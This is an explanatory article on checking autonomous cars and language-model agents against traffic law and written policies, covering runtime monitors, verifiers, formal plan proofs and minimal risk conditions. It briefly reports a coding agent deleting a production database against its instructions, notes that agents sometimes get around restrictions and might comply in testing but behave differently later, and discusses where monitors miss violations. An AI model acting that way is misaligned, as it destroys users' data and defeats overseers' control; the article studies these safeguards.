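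Repair failed in a quarter of the cases that involved giving way. In some scenarios, the car could no longer avoid breaking the rule. In others, the method may have missed a lawful trajectory because of its approximations. When repair fails, a car could choose the trajectory that breaks the rules least, or use a fallback that avoids a collision.

Across all scenarios, a repair took 114 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.6 metres. More than 96% of repairs finished within the real van's 200-millisecond planning cycle, and the rest would have been too late. The team measured these times on a server processor, but its program was written in Python and used only one thread, so a faster version should be possible. Repairs tended to take less time as a collision came closer, because the car had fewer options left to search.

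The method is much faster than the half-hour check of the cruise control program mainly because it tests one trajectory against one predicted future. In the simulator, the prediction assumed that other vehicles would keep their current acceleration. If the car ahead braked sharply instead, a trajectory that had passed the check could break the safe-distance rule, and the monitor would detect the violation only in a later cycle.

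### A safe manoeuvre in reserve

A wrong prediction is more serious when it could cause a crash. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff therefore account for every movement that other road users could make within stated limits.

Before the car follows a new trajectory, their software calculates the area that each road user could occupy at each moment. It then plans a fail-safe trajectory, which follows the intended one briefly before branching off to safety, for example by braking or changing lane. The car may proceed only if this condition holds at every moment t up to the end of the fail-safe trajectory:

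O_car(t) ∩ O_others(t) = ∅

Here O_car(t) is the area the car could occupy at time t, allowing for imperfect steering and sensor noise, and O_others(t) is the area any other road user could occupy at that time. The formula means that the two areas never overlap.

As the car drives on, the software looks for another fail-safe trajectory that branches off later. The car continues as intended if the software finds one before the current branching point, and otherwise carries out the manoeuvre it already has. That manoeuvre is still safe because the earlier check covered everything the other road users could have done in the meantime. A car that starts with a verified manoeuvre therefore always has one available. A separate memory stores the latest manoeuvre, so the car can still carry it out if the planning computer fails.

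Pek and colleagues tried this on a motorway, where a vehicle in the next lane might cut in front of the car, and in a city, where a pedestrian stepped into the road against a red light. Their program computed a safe manoeuvre in 16 milliseconds on the motorway and 14 in the city.

The check can only cover the next few seconds because the other vehicles' possible positions spread out so quickly. If a vehicle can accelerate at up to 8 metres per second squared, it could be 4 metres further along the road after one second than at constant speed (½ × 8 × 1²), and 36 metres further after three seconds (½ × 8 × 3²). With a longer horizon, the possible positions would soon fill the whole road and leave the car nowhere to go.

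In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024) use the same idea to choose between manoeuvres. Each part of their planner must supply a fail-safe trajectory with its proposal. In one simulation, they deliberately made the lane-change program too optimistic, and the car pulled out in front of a fast vehicle and crashed. With the check switched on, the software rejected the lane change and kept the car in its lane until the other vehicle had passed. If every proposal fails, the car continues its last manoeuvre, then tries its stored fail-safe trajectory, and finally makes an emergency stop, which is allowed without verification so that the car always has an option available.

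### What the guarantee takes on trust

The fail-safe check proves that the car will not collide with the road users it has detected, provided they stay within the assumed limits. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call a related goal "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. They tested their method on critical situations recorded in real city traffic. The car carried out only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored all other road users. The team ran these tests in simulation, and the software looked three to six seconds ahead, according to the Technical University of Munich's account of the work, *The accident preventers* (2020).

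The earlier framework assumes that vehicles do not reverse, accelerate beyond a set speed, or change into a lane with oncoming traffic. The software drops an assumption for a road user only after that road user breaks it, and by then the stored manoeuvre may no longer be safe.

The tests also assumed that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 metres per second squared. At that rate, a person standing still would need more than two seconds to reach a normal walking speed of 1.4 metres per second. A child dashing into the road would easily exceed that acceleration.

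Like the proofs about an agent's beliefs, this proof depends on the sensors. It allows for errors in the measured position and speed of detected pedestrians, but not for pedestrians the car fails to detect.

Avoiding a collision is only one legal duty. In the motorway test, the fail-safe trajectory took the car onto the shoulder, which many traffic codes reserve for emergencies. This is probably the right choice when the alternative is a crash, but the proof does not address whether it is lawful. Lin and colleagues' rule check covers more of the law than the fail-safe check, which covers only collisions, but it considers one predicted future instead of every future within the fail-safe check's assumptions.

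### When the car crosses a border

Neither system learns new rules while driving. Lin and colleagues state that their formal rules stay fixed during deployment. But the formulas are separate from the planner, so developers can replace them. Esterle and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that replacing rules is much harder when programmers build them into the planner's code or a neural network learns them from examples.

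A rule requiring a five-second wait at stop lines would only mean changing a number, but a rule about school buses with flashing lights would require the car to recognise the buses and the lights.

The scores that guide the solver come from models trained on German traffic, so they could be less accurate elsewhere. Less accurate scores would probably slow repairs or make more of them fail, but they would not let an unlawful trajectory through, because the monitor checks the result against the formulas.

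The fail-safe check is harder to use abroad. In the notation S, D ⊨ R, traffic rules are part of both R, what the car must do, and D, what it assumes others will do, so both change at a border. Manas and colleagues note that turning right at a red light is legal in most American states but illegal in some countries. Suppose developers prepared a car for a country that forbids the turn and let it assume that drivers wait for green. In an American city, another driver could lawfully turn into the car's path, and the stored manoeuvre might not allow for that. The developers could drop the assumption everywhere, but the car would then have to drive more cautiously at every junction.

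Developers can also adapt a design before the car goes on sale. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) uses formal logic to adapt a car design that complies with British law for the United States. It sorts legal rules into four levels by how binding they are. If two rules at the same level conflict, users can give priority to the target country's rule. This makes the choice between conflicting rules explicit, but people still select and encode the rules in advance.

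### Language models that read the local code

Language models may be able to read the foreign traffic code directly. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, LLaDA, which is built on OpenAI's GPT-4. LLaDA takes the car's current plan, a description of the scene, a note of anything unexpected and the local driver's handbook. GPT-4 suggests keywords, the software uses them to find relevant paragraphs in the handbook, and GPT-4 rewrites the plan to fit those paragraphs. When a driver from San Francisco plans to turn right at a red light in New York City, LLaDA advises against the turn unless a sign permits it.

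The team trained a planner on driving in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and tested it with LLaDA in Boston, where traffic keeps right. LLaDA's guidance reduced the average distance between the planned path and a human driver's path from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. These improvements are very small, and neither measure shows whether the car obeyed Massachusetts law.

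The team also showed 24 people eight cases, along with the relevant local law. About 70% of the answers rated the instructions as strictly following that law. In a separate test of 200 examples, LLaDA gave no dangerous advice about stop signs, red lights, heavy rain or pedestrians. But the right response in these situations is much the same in most countries, so the test barely measures how well LLaDA adapts to local rules.

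One published example contains a mistake that is easy to miss. A Californian driver on a German motorway has an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, and LLaDA advises moving to the right. Li and colleagues present this as a success, although they also note that pulling over to the right is the American rule and is not standard in Germany. In slow traffic on a German motorway, drivers in the left lane must move left and the others right to open a corridor between them, so the advice is wrong for a driver in the left lane.

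LLaDA was too slow to control a car continuously. Newer models are faster and more capable than GPT-4, so its speed and error rate are a poor guide to what is possible now. More recent work also gives the model more structure. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and labelled each with the road features and conditions to which it applies. A provision comes into force for the car when:

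K ⊆ Q

K is the set of labels on the provision, and Q is the set of labels that describe the current scene. The formula means that every label in K must also be in Q. For example, a rule labelled "road" and "work zone" applies only if the car has recognised both. If its cameras miss the work zone, the software does not retrieve the rule.

A small language model, Qwen3-8B, then turns the retrieved provisions into lists of what the car must and must not do. The team compared these with lists written by people for 896 combinations of road features. On a scale from 0 to 1 for shared words, the system scored 0.73 for required behaviour and 0.77 for forbidden behaviour, while the best alternative methods scored 0.36 and 0.39.

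This is a clear improvement, but counting shared words is a weak test of legal accuracy. "Overtake on the left only" and "overtake on the right only" share four of their five words, so they would score 0.8 despite requiring opposite things. The team also measured similarity in meaning, and the system scored 0.59 and 0.70.

Jian and colleagues then added legal requirements to maps of more than 1,500 kilometres of road in nine robotaxi areas in the United States and China. The method can therefore produce output for both countries, but they report its accuracy only for Chinese law.

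They also tested a monitor based on the method during a driving competition in China, where 20 automated cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic. More than half of the cars failed to give way properly, and 17 crossed lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. This is good evidence that rules derived this way can detect real violations, but the monitor checked only what the cars had done, not their plans.

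### Why adapting a plan does not verify it

When a language model rewrites a plan for a new country, the new plan probably suits the local law better. Verifying that it complies would require a statement of the law that is independent of the plan, and a test of whether the plan satisfies it. LLaDA has neither, since the same model interprets the handbook and changes the plan. If it misreads an exception, the new plan will contain the mistake and nothing will detect it. Li and colleagues leave safety guarantees for the model's output to future work. Manas and colleagues add that language models may invent rules or reach inconsistent conclusions, and that formal verification cannot yet handle such systems.

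The two approaches could work together, with a language model translating the foreign code into formulas and a checker like Lin and colleagues' testing every trajectory against them in about a tenth of a second. Translation would again be the weak point. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, reports that GPT-4 translated traffic rules into metric temporal logic with about 73% accuracy. Newer models would probably do better, but even a few wrong formulas would make the check unreliable.

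Manas and colleagues describe a safer method in which legal experts write the rules in a restricted form of English, and a conventional program converts them into logical formulas in the same way every time. The experts can then check the English instead of the formulas. But they would have to finish this work before the car reached the border, so the car could apply the new rules on arrival but could not interpret them on its own.

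## Software agents checked against written rules

Experts can write formal traffic rules before a car reaches a border, but software agents often get their rules as large amounts of ordinary text. Many of these agents run on a language model, which acts by making "tool calls" to other programs, for example to send an email or cancel a booking. Their rules come from the model's developer, the company that deploys the agent, its users and the law.

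Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, estimate how many rules applied to MyCity, a New York City chatbot for small businesses. Journalists had reported that it gave wrong advice on matters such as tips, cash payments and tenant lockouts. The team had a language model list the relevant city, state and federal legal frameworks, and it found 141 over repeated passes. In a sample of 30, the model counted about 15 provisions per framework, which suggests roughly 2,100 in total. This total is only a guide to the scale, since a single pass found just 21 frameworks. Most of the provisions are irrelevant to any one question.

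Developers usually put the rules in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow them, which doesn't always work. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's production database, although its instructions explicitly forbade destructive operations. A separate checker can examine each action before it takes effect. Some checkers are trained models that read the rules as text, while others evaluate the rules as logic.

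### A verifier that reads the rules

Pitis and colleagues trained a small language model to check many rules at once. It takes the agent's context (its instructions, the conversation and any earlier tool results), the proposed reply or action, and a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" For each question, it gives the probabilities that the rule is satisfied, violated or not applicable.

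The verifier encodes the context once and reuses it for every question. It answers each question using the context but not the other questions, so adding a rule cannot change the verdict on another one. On a single H100 GPU, the verifier checked 1,000 questions against a context of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) in 1.81 seconds. Each further question adds less than 2 milliseconds, so checking one question for each of MyCity's 2,100 provisions would take about 3.7 seconds.

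Someone still has to turn the rules into questions. A question such as "Does this response comply with all relevant SEC regulations?" is too broad. A rule is out of scope if nobody could judge compliance from the record of what the agent read and did. The team mostly used language models to write the questions, which is much easier than writing formulas but can also go wrong.

To test the verifier on regulations, the team wrote 52 questions from five sets of rules. It trained the verifier on three of them: the transparency article of the EU's AI Act, the GDPR article on telling people how their data will be used, and an American rule on investment advice. It held out the other two, American health privacy rules and a security standard for card payments, to test the verifier on unfamiliar rules. On the three sets used in training, the verifier was right 88.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4,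 which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, was right 83.9% of the time. On the two held-out sets, the verifier scored 77.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.5%.

This comparison somewhat favours the verifier, which was trained on more than 2,000 examples of when a rule counts as applicable in the benchmark, while GPT-5.4 was given only the questions. A version of the verifier without that training scored about 68% on both tests. More than half of the cases in the second test used questions from the familiar regulations in new settings, so accuracy on entirely new rules could be lower than 77.7%.

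For enforcement, the most important figure is how many violations the verifier misses. The next table includes a third test, on 50 real phone calls about insurance benefits. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Test | Violations it flagged | Violations it marked "satisfied" | Violations it marked "not applicable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar regulations | 87.4% | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Test with unfamiliar regulations | 73.0% | 11.1% | 15.9% |
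| Insurance calls | 75.1% | 19.4% | 5.5% |

If the agent's software allowed an action whenever a rule was marked "not applicable", 27% of the violations in the second test would get past the check. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on that test, catching 75.5% of violations. It also caught 86.1% of violations in the insurance calls, but with more false alarms.

Having a person review uncertain verdicts would not help much, because the verifier was usually confident when it missed a violation. In the insurance test, reviewing the 30% of calls with the least certain verdicts would raise the share of violating calls detected from 84.7% to only 87.4%. Pitis and colleagues recommend using the verifier for monitoring and for referring cases to a stronger judge, not for enforcement on its own.

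False alarms also increase with the number of rules. A verifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the rules an action obeys would raise about ten false alarms for every lawful action it checked against 1,000 rules.

The verifier is more convincing as a filter. On a benchmark of 543 conversations, it picked the three rules each conversation seemed most likely to have broken, and a larger model then examined only those. Together they scored 0.946 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed violations and false alarms, compared with 0.922 when the larger model read all the rules. In every failing conversation, the three rules included the broken one. However, each of these conversations broke exactly one rule, which makes them simpler than most legal problems.

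### Two meanings of "not applicable"

The verifier uses the same label when a rule does not apply, such as a rule about children's data in a conversation between adults, and when the record does not show whether the agent complied. An agent can ignore a rule that does not apply, but it may need to ask someone if compliance is unclear.

Pitis and colleagues suggest checking separately whether a rule's conditions hold. Their regulation benchmark doesn't measure how well the verifier recognises unclear cases, because all 304 "not applicable" answers in the main test set concern rules that did not apply. An agent in an unfamiliar jurisdiction would probably meet unclear cases often, since its records may lack facts that only the new law makes relevant.

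### Language models for facts, logic for rules

TRAC, a system described in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), uses a language model only to establish the facts and uses temporal logic to check whether the agent has followed the rules. At each step, a labeller, which can be a language model, determines from what has happened which basic facts are true, such as "the customer has paid". A monitor then updates each rule to show what the agent must still do to obey it.

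One of their examples is that an agent must not ship a product until payment is confirmed. As a formula, with U for "until", this is:

¬ship U paid

Until payment arrives or the agent ships, the formula stays the same. If payment arrives first, the formula becomes true and the monitor can stop checking it. If the agent ships first, the formula becomes false and the monitor reports a violation. Even this short formula is slightly stricter than the English rule, because in standard temporal logic it also requires that payment eventually arrives. An agent whose customer never paid would not satisfy the formula, even though the agent had done nothing wrong.

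Alamdari and colleagues proved that if every label is correct and no relevant fact is missing, TRAC never reports a violation that later events could undo. They tested it on records of agents planning deliveries, cooking and doing science experiments in simulations. When a small language model did the labelling, TRAC found violations more accurately than much larger models that judged the records directly.

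Giving the larger models the correct facts did not reliably improve their judgements, so their difficulty seems to be keeping track of the order of events. In a separate test, smaller models began to make more mistakes when two relevant events were about ten steps apart. Newer models may do better. The test also treated the team's formulas as the correct version of the rules, so it measured errors in recognising facts but not errors in translating the rules into formulas.

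TRAC can add a formula for a new rule while it runs, without rebuilding the monitor, provided the labeller already recognises the facts in the formula. Pitis and colleagues point out that their verifier could act as the labeller, since it can answer many factual questions at once.

The basic version of TRAC reports what has already happened. An extended version tries to prevent violations by sampling what the agent might do over the next three steps. If the risk of a violation is high, it reminds the agent of the rule, picks the safest of several possible actions or uses another model's answer. For every model and environment the team tested, at least one of these methods reduced violations. But the samples might not include the mistake the agent goes on to make, so this version doesn't guarantee compliance.

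### Checking each action with a solver

Other systems check the proposed tool call itself. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which records every tool call and its result. When the model proposes another call, Agent-C adds it to the record and checks whether the record would still satisfy the rules, using a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. If not, the model has to generate a different call.

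One rule requires a shop's customer service agent to identify the customer by email before looking up an order, and the order must belong to that customer. With another safeguard, which relied on a language model, the agent looked up an order and revealed its details before identifying the customer. Agent-C blocks the lookup until the agent has identified the customer. In tests on retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks.

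### Proving the whole plan

Agent-C checks one tool call at a time, so an agent can start a task lawfully and then have no lawful way to finish it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by verifying a complete plan before the agent makes any tool call. This is close to the runtime self-verification that Dennis and Fisher had in mind.

A language model writes the plan as a set of states, with conditions that determine which step comes next. A program verifier called Dafny then tries to prove that every tool call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible run obeys the policy. In one example, an airline lets customers cancel only within 24 hours of booking and only if none of the flights has departed. The agent's plan checks the booking time but not whether any flight has departed. Dafny rejects the plan, and the model gets an explanation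 and tries again, up to eight times.

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four language models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail and office work. SOTERIA never broke the formal rules, while the alternative systems complied in at most 93% of the tasks in any test. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative.

However, most of the improvement in compliance did not come from verifying the plan. The team added the parts of the system one at a time and measured the share of airline tasks without a violation:

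| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 54% |
| Verified plan | 80% | 56% |
| Verified plan built from ready-made parts | 80% | 58% |
| The same, with a monitor that blocks unlawful calls | 100% | 100% |

A proof about a plan is of little use if the agent doesn't follow the plan. The unmanned aircraft's Executive carries out its stored plans exactly, but a language model may depart from a plan it has just written. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, three of 68 plans also did not pass verification within the permitted attempts. For those three, SOTERIA would use the best partly verified plan and rely on the monitor.

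The verified plan helps in ways that a monitor cannot. If a policy requires the agent to read a file back after changing it, Dafny can reject a plan that omits this step, while a monitor can block forbidden steps but cannot make the agent carry out a missing one. The agent can also consult the plan for a permitted way to continue when the monitor blocks a call.

SOTERIA makes a new plan each time the customer replies, which makes it more expensive to run. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost 12.5 cents on average, compared with 3.1 cents for the same model without safeguards.

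### What perfect compliance leaves out

SOTERIA's perfect score means the agent obeyed the formulas, which might not match the policy. He et al. had a language model draft the formulas and then checked them by hand. While reviewing the results, they still found rules they had encoded wrongly or left out, and corrected them.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model turn airline and retail policies into rules that a program could enforce, and measured how often the drafts were defective. Their software had to repair or reject 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. One draft turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool, including the tools that authenticate users, until the user was authenticated. The agent could never have started work under this rule. Simple automatic checks caught this kind of mistake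 without a solver.

With the repaired rules in force, the share of the agent's changes to company data that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Each decision took microseconds. Yu and colleagues counted violations against a separate reference version of the policy. This is a harder test than checking an agent against the same formulas that control it, so the remaining violations are a better guide to what automatic translation misses.

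*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. Its system checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and in tests it blocked every call that the Lean policy forbade. But when a language model judged the conversations against the original written policy, it flagged 5.6% of them, compared with 9.7% without the safeguard. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, though the Lean policy covers only rules that a program can enforce on tool calls.

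Sankar and colleagues' system also handles facts more carefully, taking them from the company's own records instead of the language model, so falsely claiming in a message that the customer has approved a payment has no effect. If a fact is missing, the system refuses the call. In a security test where the system was allowed to read data but not change it, direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%. But the success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of them involved changing data.

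### Sending a customer's data abroad

Suppose an assistant at a European company wants to send a customer's file to a supplier. A simplified, invented rule lets personal data leave the EU only if the customer currently consents. The learned verifier would get a question such as "If this action sends personal data outside the EU, does the customer currently consent?" A formal monitor would use:

□((send ∧ personal ∧ outside_EU) ⇒ consent)

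The results depend on what the company's records contain:

| Situation | Learned verifier | Formal monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The records show consent | Should answer "satisfied" | Allows the transfer |
| The customer consented but withdrew months later | Should answer "violated", but may overlook the withdrawal | Blocks the transfer if the consent record is up to date |
| Nothing shows where the supplier keeps its data | Should answer "not applicable", as it would for a file without personal data | Blocks the transfer only if developers treat missing facts as grounds for refusal |
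| The file has names in an attachment that the software overlooks | Probably answers "not applicable" | Allows the transfer, because it takes "personal" to be false |
| A new law also requires a contract with the supplier | Can check a new question immediately | Needs a new formula and a way to find out about the contract |

In the third situation, the company could add the question "Is the supplier's server outside the EU?" If the records show that the server is in France, the verifier should answer "no", and the rule does not apply. If the records don't give a location, "not applicable" can only mean that the location is unknown, so the assistant can ask a person before sending the file.

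The formal monitor does better in the second situation because it does not have to find the withdrawal in months of correspondence.

The main advantage of a learned verifier for an agent that encounters a new rule is that it can start checking immediately. He and colleagues needed a few hours to formalise each set of policies into between 24 and 41 formulas. At ten formulas an hour, MyCity's 2,100 provisions would take one person more than five working weeks. An assistant with its first customer in a new country would need only the rules for the task at hand. Unlike an aircraft approaching a border, it can often wait a few hours for someone to formalise them. Until then, the company running the assistant could use a learned verifier to flag likely problems and have a person approve anything that would be hard to undo, such as sending personal data abroad.

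### Should obedience be part of the agent?

All these checkers work from outside the language model. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that developers should design agents to obey the law themselves. People use computers to commit crimes and other legal wrongs, so agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts could increasingly do things that would be illegal if a person did them. O'Keefe and colleagues see this as a severe risk to life, liberty and the rule of law. They would give agents legal duties without making them legal persons, and present the proposal as a first step that leaves many questions open.

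The case for agents that check their plans against the law is strongest in government. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that it is essential to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before entrusting them with government power. Human officials can refuse an illegal order, and replacing them with agents that always follow orders would remove that protection.

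Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts much of the legal side of the proposal. Giving duties to something that is not a legal person has a precedent in Spanish law, which recognises entities without legal personality. The paper objects on technical grounds that research on AI alignment gives reason to doubt that developers can make an agent's obedience to the law last. An agent might comply during testing and behave differently later.

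Outside checkers partly avoid this problem, because they can block an unlawful tool call whatever led the model to propose it. They still depend on every important action passing through them, and agents sometimes get around restrictions. They also offer little protection against an official who gives illegal orders if that official's department chooses the rules and can switch the checker off. An independent body could control the checker, but it would need the power to stop the agent over the department's objections.

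## Stopping when no behaviour has been verified

Dennis and Fisher advise that an agent that has never seen the local rules should most likely stop, if it can. To do this, the agent has to detect that its proofs no longer cover its situation. It then has to reach a state in which it can wait safely and lawfully, which is harder for some agents than for others.

### Noticing that the old proof no longer applies

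Two years before the proposal, *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) described an architecture that would let a system notice this for itself. A decision-making agent consults a "self model", which describes the system's parts and how each should behave, and a "safety model", which contains the limits that its certification assumed. Two further models cover the system's tasks and its dealings with people. The paper uses "self-certification" to mean checking whether the system is still within its certified limits, so that it can decide whether to carry on.

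The self model might state, for example, that a sensor sends 20 readings a second. If the rate drops to 10, the agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty and rely on others. In a longer example, an unmanned aircraft must report its status to its operator at least once a second:

□◇≤1 send

The self model defines a working antenna as one that can both send and receive:

working ⇔ (send ∧ receive)

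When the antenna is damaged, a monitor reports that the aircraft can no longer send and warns the agent of a safety-critical failure. This report may be wrong, because the definition of a non-working antenna includes one that has lost only its ability to receive. Fisher and colleagues therefore have the agent assess the failure before it reacts, since acting on the first warning would sometimes cause an unnecessary emergency landing. The assessment may show that the aircraft can still send or that another part can do the antenna's job. The agent makes an emergency landing only as a last resort.

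The team expects the system only to detect that it is leaving its limits, or is about to, and to act so that the problem gets no worse. The system is not expected to re-certify itself. Certification is a legal judgement made by an independent body, so an agent that verified its own plans against a new law would still not have certified itself.

New laws are also harder to detect than broken antennas. The safety model comes from the original certification and contains only the limits that mattered then. A fully working aircraft that flew from Britain into France would be within all of them, unless British airspace was one of the limits. Developers would have to include the territory and the version of the rules among the certified limits. The agent could then treat crossing a border or receiving notice of new rules like exceeding any other limit.

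### Cars, aircraft and half-finished transactions

A car can stay stopped for hours if it finds a suitable place, but an aeroplane in flight has to perform another manoeuvre instead. A small drone can hover, but only until its battery runs low.

Landing immediately can also be dangerous. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a delivery drone that must land in place whenever it loses its wireless connection, and may land on a delivery robot working below. This is more likely in a city than in a suburb, because buildings block the signal. One solution is to have the drone land only in zones chosen beforehand, such as roofs, where the ground robot never goes.

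Software can stop instantly, but stopping partway through a task may leave things worse than before it began. Suppose an assistant is changing a customer's flight. It has cancelled the old ticket and is about to buy the new one when it learns of a new rule on handling passport data. If it stops there, the customer has no ticket. Databases avoid a similar problem by grouping steps into a "transaction", which either finishes completely or has no effect, but this only covers records that the database controls. After cancelling a ticket, sending an email or paying another company, the assistant can at best try to repair the damage with a further action, such as asking for a refund, and that action might also break the new rule.

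Developers can reduce this risk by ordering steps so that the agent can stop safely partway through. If the assistant reserved the new seat before cancelling the old one, it could stop between the two steps and the customer would still have a seat. Developers could also mark where a task can safely pause and have the agent check for new rules there.

### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car cannot finish a trip, it should reach what road engineers call a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a driver or an automated system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash. The reasons for stopping include a breakdown and leaving the "operational design domain", the set of conditions the system is designed for. A country whose rules nobody checked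 would normally lie outside that domain.

The definition is weaker than the name suggests. BSI's first version, from January 2020, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised". The second, published five months later, requires only that the stop reduce the risk. Neither version covers other harms, such as blocking an ambulance.

Standards also leave open where the car should stop. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, stopping straight ahead and stopping within the lane. A 2022 commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) proposed ranking stopping places, from an active lane of traffic through narrow and wide shoulders to a car park or the front of a hospital emergency department. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* also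 argues for a hierarchy, because a car with a minor fault can reach better places than one with a serious fault. A car that stops only because it lacks a proof has no fault, so it should be able to reach one of the best places.

The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. CTV News reported that countries approved identical texts under two international agreements, and that officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer that gets a car approved in one can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada adopted the rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the two texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.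 The texts harmonise what manufacturers must show before selling a car, but each country keeps its own traffic law. A car could therefore have valid approval in a country whose traffic rules it has never been checked against.

The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is a weaker claim than "minimal". They specify when a car must reach this condition but not how or where. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed explanation of the rules describes a car at a complete stop with the parking brake on. The examples range from stopping in the lane to leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking spot. The guidance was still in draft at the time of UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which scheduled further work for September.

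Regulators may not hear about unsafe stops. The engineering body SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the UN text did not require manufacturers to report a car that stopped itself in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place (SAE's *ADS* (2026)). China's new national standard is clearer about where a car should stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, cars that rely on a person to take over when asked should preferably stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, but may stop in the lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027.

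### The car that pulled over after a crash

Pulling over is usually better than stopping in the lane, but it can be much worse. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

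In a recall report to the federal road safety regulator that November, Cruise explained that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The software then did what it was designed to do after a side impact, which was to clear the road.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

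A formal requirement could have missed the fault. Consider a rule that a car must not move if it believes there is a person underneath:

□(B person_underneath ⇒ ¬A move)

The taxi would have satisfied this formula, because it had no such belief. A safer version makes the car stay still after a crash unless it has positive grounds for moving:

□((B crash ∧ ¬B nobody_underneath) ⇒ ¬A move)

Under the second formula, the car stays in place when information is missing. A car that cannot detect what is underneath it would therefore block the road after every minor bump until someone came to check.

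### A fleet that stopped to ask

Staying put caused trouble in the same city two years later. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes driverless taxis standing in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. Their operator, Waymo, had about 1,000 cars in the city. It suspended service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon, and tow truck operators spent hours removing cars in between, according to *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025).

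Waymo programs its cars to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* quotes a statement in which Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed the answers. Some of the waiting cars blocked other Waymo cars.

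Most crossings evidently went well. Waymo also said that most active trips finished before the cars returned to their depots or pulled over. Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A design that handles uncertainty in one car can fail when it arises in hundreds at once.

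Smith has argued that a stop should have to meet a minimum standard to count as a minimal risk condition, and he saw the jams as evidence for this. He also raises the possibility that remote workers could reach the cars but the cars rejected everything they suggested. An agent with a strict legal checker could have the same problem, since the checker can reject a person's advice like any other plan. Three days after the power cut, Waymo promised to strengthen its software to handle outages better (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025).

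A new traffic rule would affect a whole fleet in the same way, because every car would learn of it at about the same time. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask a team of 20 people one question, and each answer takes two minutes. The team answers ten questions a minute, so the last car waits 100 minutes. Waymo's workers had to judge each junction separately, but a question about what a new rule means has the same answer for every car, so the company could answer it once and send the answer to the whole fleet.

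### Software that looks for a way round

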